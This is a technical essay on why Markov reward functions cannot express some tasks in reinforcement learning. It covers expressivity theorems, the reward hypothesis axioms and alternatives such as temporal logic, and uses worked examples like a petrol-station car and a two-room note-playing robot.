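# Why reward functions are an incomplete way to specify tasks, and what temporal logic, demonstrations and natural language offer instead

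## What does it mean to specify a task with a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error how to act. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. In most applications somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that determines the reward for each step. That person usually wants a particular outcome, such as a warehouse robot putting boxes on the right shelves, and rarely cares about the number itself.

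A task specification is any description that determines which behaviour counts as doing the task, or which of two behaviours does it better. Reinforcement learning usually uses reward functions, which have a large practical advantage because an algorithm can maximise a number without any concept of boxes or shelves. But that number can represent the task badly, even when the task is very simple.

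### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. A car starts at s₀, where it can stay (action a) or drive to a petrol station, s₁ (action b). From the station it can only return to s₀. Every transition probability is 0 or 1. The task is to visit the station exactly once, to save time and petrol.

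A policy, written π, is a rule that picks the agent's actions. In general, it can depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it must treat every moment at s₀ alike. The car therefore never goes if the policy always picks a, and keeps going out if it always picks b. Tossing a coin at s₀ also fails, because the car will sooner or later go out again, and will keep doing so. To do the task, the car needs at least one bit of memory to record whether it has already gone, so that it can drive if it hasn't and stay if it has.

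One run of a policy produces a trajectory, τ, the sequence of states and actions. A Markov reward, R(s, a, s′), attaches a number to each transition and ignores everything earlier. If the transitions along a trajectory earn r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two jobs. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the run never ends. Discounting also makes early rewards count for more than late ones, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goals sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops after any given step. Where the policy or the environment does involve chance, the algorithm maximises the expected return, the average over all possible trajectories weighted by their probability, and a policy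 is optimal if no other has a higher one.

### The obvious reward for the petrol station

A designer who wants the car to visit the station might well give a reward of 1 for each arrival and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Behaviour | Rewards | Return | Exactly one visit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never goes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | No |
| Goes once, on the first move | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 | Yes |
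| Shuttles forever | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | about 5.26 | No |

The last figure comes from a reward at every second step: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. If γ is the chance of continuing after each step, so that a run has a one-in-ten chance of stopping each time, this is the average number of visits per run. So an algorithm that works perfectly will produce a car that shuttles.

Changing the discount factor does not help, because shuttling earns 1/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 for every γ above 0. Assigning different rewards to the transitions does not help either, as a short proof will show.

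### The task and the signal

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between defining a task and expressing it. In its example, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice faces a task-definition question (what is the task?) and then a task-expression question (what signal will convey it to Bob?). The paper proposes treating reward as an answer to the second. In the case of the shuttling car, Alice wants the car to arrive exactly once, but she mistranslates this into a reward of 1 for every arrival. If the reward were itself the task, the car would be performing it perfectly by shuttling, and there would be no error.

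Alice may need to give more than a goal in answer to the first question. Abel and colleagues use a standard textbook example, a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Most people would want a specification to include that too.

Reward is also confusing because it can both define the task and give the agent hints that help it learn faster. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, call these hints "bread crumbs". In chess, a reward for winning defines the task, and a bonus for each captured piece would be a bread crumb.

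*Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania (Wen, 2019), gives an example that shows why designers add intermediate rewards. A robot hand should reach an object within ten time steps. If the reward is 1 when the hand gets there and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward equals the probability of success, so any policy that maximises one maximises the other. This reward defines the task very well, but it is hard to learn from because nearly every early attempt earns 0, and the zeros don't show which attempt came closest. Intermediate rewards provide that feedback, but poorly chosen ones can change which policy is optimal and so, in effect, change the task.

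The reward hypothesis is the much broader claim behind all this. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a "received scalar signal", the reward. The petrol station example does not refute the hypothesis, because its wording does not require the signal to be Markov. A reward that depended on earlier visits could give 1 for the first arrival and subtract 1 for every later one, and the car would then do best by visiting once, on its first move. How much the hypothesis covers depends on what one counts as a goal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold.

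### Three gaps between reward and task performance

Someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to write down a particular reward function and run a particular algorithm on it. Wen points out that anybody who does this for a robot relies on a usually unstated assumption: "The more expected reward a policy gets, the better task performance it has." Task performance here means how well the policy does what the specification demands, for instance its probability of visiting the station exactly once. The assumption holds trivially in board games and video games, where the score defines the task, and many of the famous successes of reinforcement learning come from such games. Most real tasks have no score, so the designer has to invent a reward as a surrogate for task performance. Wen names three ways in which the reward and task performance can diverge.

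**The best policy for the surrogate may not be best at the task.** The shuttling car is an example. Wen attributes this to a mismatch between how people design rewards and how they use them. A designer typically looks for a reward under which *some* optimal policy does the task, but the user needs *every* optimal policy to do it, since the algorithm may return any of them. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including the right one.

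The mismatch is harder to spot when a task has several objectives. A reward for driving might be a weighted sum of terms for speed, comfort and distance from other cars. In general, designers can't tell from the weights how the resulting policy will drive until they train it and observe its behavior.

Abel and colleagues measured a mild version of this gap in their grid, where the agent's moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. They chose as the target two very cautious policies, which avoid any risk of falling into the fire by relying on slips to make progress near it. Under a reward computed for those policies, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, quickly found one of them. Under the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a match on average over 50 runs. The result shows that a sensible reward can define a slightly different task from the one somebody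 had in mind. It isn't evidence that the usual reward is bad, since the experimenters picked the cautious policies themselves.

**A reward that works in one environment may fail in another.** If the petrol station had no way out, a reward of 1 per arrival would work well, because going at once would earn 1, waiting would earn less, and never going would earn 0. If a road back to s₀ were then added, the same reward would make the car shuttle back and forth, even though the task hadn't changed. A designer who had tested the reward only in the first environment would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

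Abel and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for some tasks and sets of environments with the same states and actions, each environment has a reward function that captures the task but no single reward function captures it in all of them. They conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit. That seems to me a little too strong, since the theorem shows that such cases exist but leaves open how common they are, and they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a single reward function for a finite list of environments whenever one exists. But the algorithm requires that list, which the designer of a household robot does not have.

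**The algorithm may not find the optimum.** In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights in the direction that seems to raise the return. Neither the return nor the task performance is a convex function of the weights (in convex problems, such adjustments reliably lead to the best solution), so training can get stuck at a worse one. Wen cites findings that the network's structure, the learning rate and even the random seed can drastically change the result. So even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee a policy that does the task.

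Unlike the other two gaps, this one has little to do with reward. An agent that learns from a logical formula or from demonstrations will often use the same networks and the same kind of training, and can get stuck in the same way. A separate specification can help someone notice the failure, which is hard to do from the return alone. Under the reward of 1 per arrival, a car that waits six steps, visits the station, comes back and immediately visits again has a return of 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.96. That is between the returns of two correct runs, 1 for visiting once on the first move and 0.9 for visiting once on the second. Someone who saw only the returns could not tell the failure from the successes, but would see it immediately by checking the trajectory against "exactly once".

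Seven years after the dissertation, writing the reward function is still a key challenge in deploying reinforcement learning agents, according to Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They tested an apparent shortcut, having a language model write the function, on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, each with a known reward function to aim for. Even when given an extremely detailed description of that target, the model often wrote a reward function no closer to it than the one it wrote with no description of the reward.

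### Other ways to describe a task

People seldom explain tasks to each other by assigning numbers to transitions. In Wen's example, someone learning to drive studies the rules of the road, copies other drivers and notices how they react. Each of the main alternatives to reward resembles a way people ordinarily teach each other.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents logical specifications as an alternative to reward design, which can be "tedious, error-prone" and may miss complex objectives. Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of an expert doing the task. An agent can copy the behaviour directly or infer a reward function that the expert appears to maximise. Natural language lets the designer describe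 the task in ordinary words, which must then be translated into a signal that a learning algorithm can use.

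## Which tasks can no reward function express?

No Markov reward can make the petrol-station car visit exactly once. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, at least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state. This is because an agent that returns to a state has the same options as before, with the same probabilities and the same future rewards, all discounted by the same power of γ, so an action that was best there the first time is still best. The car has a choice only at s₀, which leaves two stationary deterministic policies, never going and always going. Both fail at the task, so a failing policy is optimal whatever rewards the designer assigns to the transitions.

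The returns show how this happens. Write V(π) for the expected return of policy π. A car that always goes makes a round trip and is then back where it began, two steps later, so each round trip is worth (1 − γ²)V(always). A car that goes once, on its first move, makes one round trip and then stays at s₀ for good. Its return is

V(once) = (1 − γ²)V(always) + γ²V(never)

This is a weighted average of the returns of the two failing policies, so it can never exceed both. Waiting before the trip only gives more weight to V(never). At best all three policies tie, in which case the reward doesn't rank the right one above the others.

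*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that the same result holds without discounting, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. A single trip does not change an average over infinitely many steps, so going once earns the same average reward as never going.

The car's task needs memory, and the proof depends on that. Markov rewards also can't express some tasks that a policy without memory can do.

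### Tasks that need no memory

Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which a designer, Alice, might define a task. She can divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She can rank policies, for example as great, good or terrible, without having to compare every pair. Or she can rank trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. They consider only stationary, deterministic policies.

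A reward function expresses a ranking if sorting by return gives the same ranking. There are two standards for expressing a set of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest return, with every other policy below them. The looser standard only requires each acceptable policy to have a higher return than every unacceptable one.

The main theorem is that for each of the three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward function can express. In other environments, a Markov reward function can express every task of a given kind. If there is only one state, for instance, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving the acceptable actions a higher reward than the rest.

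Some inexpressible tasks are uninteresting. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always have the same return, so no reward can favour one of them. A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. The agent may start in any square, so its position doesn't show which way it has been going.

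Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a rule that explains why no Markov reward can express this task. A reward can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal only if the set consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. On the grid, the list for every square would have to include all four directions, so every zigzag would also be optimal. The same rule shows that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would have to be just as good.

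The simplest case that Abel and colleagues give resembles the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, s₀ and s₁, and plays a high note (a₁) or a low note (a₂) in each. Its choice of note doesn't affect its movement. The notes must differ so that people can tell by ear which room the robot is in, but either room can have the high note. If π₁₂ is the policy that plays a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other policies are named the same way, then π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

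The notes have no effect on where the robot goes. The discounted number of visits to each room is therefore the same for every policy, say n₀ and n₁, and the four returns are

V(π₁₁) = n₀R(s₀, a₁) + n₁R(s₁, a₁)
V(π₂₂) = n₀R(s₀, a₂) + n₁R(s₁, a₂)
V(π₁₂) = n₀R(s₀, a₁) + n₁R(s₁, a₂)
V(π₂₁) = n₀R(s₀, a₂) + n₁R(s₁, a₁)

Adding the first two lines gives the same four terms as adding the last two, so

V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁)

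If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal, with return M, then the right-hand side is 2M. Neither π₁₁ nor π₂₂ can return more than M, so each must return exactly M, and all four policies are optimal. No reward function meets the looser standard either, because if both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the two sums could not be equal.

Each acceptable policy here is as simple as a policy can be. The task is hard to express because the right note in one room depends on what the robot routinely does in the other, while a Markov reward must score each note separately.

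### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for checking whether a particular task is expressible. For each policy π, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is then a weighted sum over all pairs of states and actions:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a)R(s, a)

The numbers ρ depend only on the environment and the policy, so the rewards are the only unknowns. Requiring two policies to tie gives a linear equation in the rewards, and requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy all these conditions with the largest possible ε. If that ε is above 0, the rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

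An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so comparing the acceptable ones with all the others would take too long. For sets of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. When an unacceptable policy is changed this way, the last version before it becomes acceptable is one of the policies checked. The original policy's return can't be higher than that version's, which the conditions already force below the return of the acceptable policies.

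The method needs rewards that can take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward function fits a ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. She also has to supply every transition probability and a list of the acceptable policies. Someone with all that information would have little need for reinforcement learning, so the algorithm is more useful for studying rewards than for designing them.

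Abel and colleagues used it to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many of them a reward function could express. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of policies in each set and how much those policies differed.

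In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and more were inexpressible under the strict standard than under the looser one. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose, but Skalse and Abate's rule suggests that at least the effects of set size and similarity are more general. If exactly two deterministic policies are optimal, they must differ in only one state, since otherwise mixing them would produce further optimal policies. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies and therefore 3,240 pairs, of which 324 differ in only one state. So if every policy visits every state, a reward function can express only a tenth of these pairs under the strict standard. It can express no set of five policies, because the number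 of optimal policies must be a product of whole numbers up to 3.

But random pairs of policies are a poor stand-in for the tasks people actually set, so these figures don't measure how often a designer will run into the problem. To judge that, it is more useful to look at kinds of task that people clearly want.

### Several objectives, caution and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three such kinds of task and find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks of each kind. They define a task as a ranking of all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random.

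**Several objectives.** Suppose a self-driving car has separate reward functions for speed and comfort, and a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. Designers already use weighted sums for driving, and with a single reward they have no other option.

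Many sensible rules are not weighted sums. Suppose three policies score (4, 4), (10, 1) and (1, 10) on speed and comfort. Someone who judges a policy by its weaker score will choose the first. But with positive weights w₁ and w₂, the other two have a combined score of 11(w₁ + w₂), which is more than twice the first policy's 4(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of them scores higher than the first. The theorem also rules out "go as fast as possible while keeping expected discomfort below a limit", and strict priorities such as "safety first, then speed", except when one of the objectives makes no difference.

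A huge penalty for accidents does not give safety strict priority. If an accident has a reward of −1,000,000 and arriving early has a reward of 1, the agent will accept any risk of an accident below one in a million to arrive early. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a single number cannot represent a preference in which one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies even the slightest chance of it. Under some further conditions, two numbers can, with the second counting only when the first is equal. A finite penalty may still be good enough in a small environment. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the risks of any two either match or differ by at least some minimum amount, and a large enough penalty will rank them all correctly. But the designer has to know that minimum to set the penalty.

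Keeping the numbers separate can also solve the problem of the two rooms. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses two rewards and requires only that each return reach a threshold. Suppose γ is 0.9, each low note earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the thresholds are 2 and −8. The discounted number of low notes then has to lie between 2 and 8. It is 0 for the robot that only plays high notes, 10 for the one that only plays low notes, and about 4.74 and 5.26 for the two acceptable policies.

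Miura explains the difference geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values of ρ, and a single reward with a threshold divides the space along a flat boundary. This boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones only if the smallest convex shapes enclosing each group don't overlap. In the two-room case, the four policies form a parallelogram with the acceptable ones at opposite corners, so these shapes are the two diagonals, which cross. Each additional reward adds a boundary, and enough of them can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, as long as no acceptable policy has the same ρ as an unacceptable one. This may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

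A cautious designer may prefer a policy that always earns a reward of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by taking the square root of the total reward, or another function that flattens as it rises. With the square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average.

For a single choice, the designer could enter the square roots as rewards. Over a whole run this doesn't work, because the return adds up rewards from many steps, and the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus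 another constant. This rescaling doesn't change attitudes to risk, so a designer who is happy with how a reward ranks trajectories cannot switch to one that makes the agent more cautious without changing the ranking.

The words "all conceivable trajectories" matter because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a suitable reward can exist in an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. They give this exception little weight because finding that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments.

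Some instructions concern what the agent could do, not just what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Such tasks are useful partly because simulations are imperfect. An agent that learns in simulation to avoid states close to danger will probably cope better with the real world than one that learns to avoid only the danger itself.

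They prove that an ordinary reward function can reproduce the ranking a modal task requires in any one environment, but that no single reward function can do so in every environment unless the task didn't really depend on what was possible. In the petrol station example, suppose that the car can also park at the station for good. A car that drives there and parks has done nothing wrong if there is a road back, because it could still go home, but it has broken the rule if there is no road back. Its trajectory is the same in both cases, so its return under any given reward function is the same too. This is also true of a car that never leaves home. The two cars should be equally acceptable when there is a road back and not when there isn't, and no fixed reward function can achieve that.

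This is better evidence than the proof of Abel and colleagues' own theorem about several environments. That proof uses two environments in which the actions have opposite effects. The task is to take a₁ in state s₁ and a₂ in state s₂. In one environment this keeps the agent in s₁, so a reward for being in s₁ works, but in the other it keeps the agent in s₂, so only a reward for being in s₂ works. However, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the right actions and −1 for the wrong ones expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that similar cases exist for these richer rewards.

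### Settling for a single policy

One objection is that Alice needs only one good policy. If she doesn't mind which room gets the low note, she can pick π₁₂ and ignore π₂₁. Skalse and Abate agree that a Markov reward can make any single stationary deterministic policy optimal. One such reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action.

But to write this reward, Alice has to know the right action in every state, which is usually what she hoped the agent would find out. This kind of reward also doesn't help with the car, because no stationary policy does that task.

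Even when the reward works, it leaves out part of what Alice wanted. Suppose the speaker in the second room can no longer play low notes. The robot could still do the task by playing a low note in the first room and a high note in the second. But the reward for π₁₂ favours a high note in the first room, so the robot plays high notes in both rooms.

A reward function can also rank imperfect policies badly. In the grid with the goal and the fire, a penalty of 1 for each wrong action makes stepping into the fire no worse than pausing on the way to the goal. Because training often fails to find the optimal policy, Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank flawed policies correctly too, so they define tasks as rankings of policies. Someone with a small problem and a reliable algorithm could reasonably require only that the reward make the right policy optimal, and far fewer tasks would then be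 inexpressible.

### Adding memory to the state

Another common reply is that these problems come from a poor choice of state. If the state includes the car's one bit of memory, a Markov reward can treat the first visit differently from later ones. How much this helps depends on the task.

| Task | What the state has to record | Is a Markov reward then enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit the station exactly once | Whether the car has gone | Yes |
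| Always move in the same direction | The previous move | Yes |
| Play different notes in the two rooms | The previous note | Yes |
| Be cautious about the total return | The total so far and the time | Yes, but the number of states may be infinite |
| Always be able to return | Which routes exist | Yes, but the agent needs a map |
| Succeed at least 95% of the time, with no credit for more | Nothing is enough | No |

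Abel and colleagues deliberately leave this option out. They take the states as given, and they doubt that rewards based on the whole history are reasonable to learn, because the number of histories grows so quickly. With four states and three actions, there are about 62 billion possible sequences of ten state–action pairs. A well-chosen memory can be much smaller, as it is for the car. But to choose it, Alice has to know which parts of the past matter to the task. She hasn't written the reward function yet, so she has to learn this from some other description of the task.

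For modal tasks, the agent has to find out what is possible. A record of the past is not enough, since the two parked cars have identical pasts. Skalse and Abate sketch, but do not implement, an algorithm in which the agent learns how well it could get back to the start from each state while it learns its main task. It uses these estimates to compute its reward.

A reward function can't express the 95% target, for a different reason. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves that even a function that can assign any number to any complete trajectory cannot express some probability thresholds. Take an environment with one successful trajectory, which scores g, and one failed trajectory, which scores h. A policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected score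 of pg + (1 − p)h. If g is larger than h, this score keeps rising with p, so a 99% success rate always scores higher than 96%. That is harmless if Alice cares only about success, because a policy with the highest possible p will meet the target if any policy can. It becomes a problem when she wants the policy that meets the target with the fewest resources, because the agent will keep using resources to gain reliability she doesn't need.

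Discounting also limits what memory can achieve. Suppose an agent has to stay out of a fire forever but stumbles in with probability p at each step. Its chance of success is 1 if p is 0, but drops to 0 if p is even slightly higher, because it is then certain to fall in eventually. Subramani and colleagues prove that discounted rewards with a finite memory cannot reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy can only produce a tiny change in the return. With γ at 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for the first fall, an agent with p = 0.001 has an expected penalty of only about 0.01. The perfectly safe policy is still optimal, but training that stops just short of it can produce a policy with an almost perfect return and no chance of doing the task.

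Markov rewards remain standard despite these limits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that this has historically had more to do with computation than with what Markov rewards can express. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and Markov rewards suit this method. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of their 17 formalisms are all intractable in general. The more practical ones also have gaps. A formula of temporal logic, for example, is either true or false of a trajectory, so in an environment without chance it can only sort deterministic policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't. It can't rank three of them as best, second best and worst, which a Markov reward can often do.

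## When is a single number enough?

Bowling and colleagues looked for general conditions that a goal must meet for a reward function to express it, rather than testing tasks one at a time. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, where a history is the finite sequence of observations and actions so far in a run. Because most runs involve chance, the preference must also rank probability distributions over histories, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. Economists call these distributions lotteries. A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good.

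Alice's preference doesn't refer to the environment, so she has to rank even lotteries that could never occur where her agent will work. But a reward function that matches her preference is right in every environment. Some tasks don't fit this scheme. "Always be able to return" is one, because two cars with identical histories can differ in what they could have done.

### The five axioms

Four of the conditions are the axioms with which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified maximising expected utility in the 1940s.

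Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two lotteries A and B. Under this axiom, someone who can have an apple or a banana must either prefer one of them or be equally happy with both, so they can't have no view.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a 2025 paper with computer-checked proofs of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, gives the usual defence that people with circular preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the item they started with and three pence less.

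Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose you will toss a coin and win chocolate if it lands tails, or a fruit you chose beforehand if it lands heads. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should choose the apple, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but is still hidden. If it shows tails, your choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, you will be glad you chose the apple.

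Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. If someone likes apples best, bananas second and chocolate least, some gamble between an apple and chocolate must be exactly as good to them as getting a banana for sure.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference meets these four axioms exactly when every outcome can be given a number, its utility u, such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. These numbers come from the break-even gambles. If an apple has utility 1, chocolate has utility 0, and a banana is exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then the banana has utility 0.7.

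When the outcomes are histories, the utilities immediately give a reward. If transition t follows history h, the reward is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose a history has utility 1 if the petrol-station car has made exactly one visit, and 0 otherwise. The car then earns 1 for its first arrival, −1 for its second, and 0 for everything else. The reward hypothesis holds in this sense for every goal that meets the four axioms. But the axioms don't relate the utility of one history to that of another, so the reward for a transition may depend on everything before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

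They therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

If γ(t) is 1, all four weights are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you spend the weekend in Rome or in Wales, and one of the two trips must begin with a three-hour wait at the station. The axiom then requires you not to care which trip has the wait. Either way, you have a 50% chance of each trip and a 50% chance of waiting. Someone who prefers Rome and would rather wait before Wales, to avoid delaying the better trip, has a γ(t) below 1.

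In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

After t, the agent must rank any two continuations in the same order as before, though the difference between them may be multiplied by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is 0, nothing that happens later matters, as at the end of a game. The petrol-station task breaks this axiom because going is better than staying before the first trip and worse afterwards, and multiplying by γ(t) can't reverse a preference. The task of playing different notes in two rooms breaks it too, because the better note in the second room depends on the note played in the first.

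The Markov reward theorem states that a preference meets all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and expected utility ranks lotteries as the preference does. To derive this formula from the axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history, give the empty history utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a whole history:

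r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This is the usual return, except that each transition has its own discount. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

They also give an algorithm that builds the reward from the preference. It uses break-even gambles to measure the utility of each transition on its own, u(t), and of the same transition twice in a row, u(t·t). Then r(t) = u(t) and, if u(t) is not 0, γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. Unlike Abel and colleagues' linear programming method, this algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities or a list of acceptable policies. But Alice has to answer a great many questions about gambles, and the result is only meaningful if her answers fit the axioms.

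### More than one number per transition

Adding memory to the state, as with the petrol-station car, can let a reward function express a goal that breaks only the fifth axiom. This doesn't help if the goal breaks any of the first four, because even rewards that depend on the whole history add up to a utility for each history, and expected utility always satisfies those four axioms.

Even when all five axioms hold, the theorem provides two numbers for each transition, a reward and a discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, under which past events may not change how the agent ranks possible futures. They prove that each transition needs a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to all later rewards. In a board game, a card that doubles all later points would have a multiplier of 2. Bowling and colleagues' γ(t) cannot exceed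 1, so their version can represent this card only if the state records that the player holds it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to drop the multipliers and simply add up rewards. Under additivity, past events cannot change even the strength of a preference. Most reinforcement learning uses one fixed γ, which requires every transition to weaken later preferences by the same factor. The usual set-up therefore assumes more about goals than the theorem does.

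### Values that cannot be compared

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should examine more critically. One of their objections concerns completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common scale, and the same might be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast.

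Lacking a common scale for two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between a walk and breakfast, you should prefer breakfast once a small treat is added to it. If you still can't choose, the original options weren't equally good. A reward function can't represent this case, because it scores any two options as either equal or one better than the other.

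*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) also rejects completeness, because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank on one scale. This is weaker evidence about task specification, since nobody sets evolution a task. Incomplete preferences are a more ordinary problem in designing a self-driving taxi. The designer may have no idea how many minutes of delay are worth one kilowatt-hour, but the taxi still has to choose a speed, and a single reward function fixes the exchange rate between delay and energy whether or not anyone has thought about it.

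### A budget for risk

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected return on one reward function while achieving at least a minimum expected return on each of the others. Hamidi and Deacon's example is an animal that must "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". A foraging trip that brings in one meal with a 10% risk of attack, for instance, would exceed a risk budget of 5%.

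| Choice | Expected meals | Risk of attack | Within budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Forage | 1 | 10% | No |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 0.5 | 5% | Yes |

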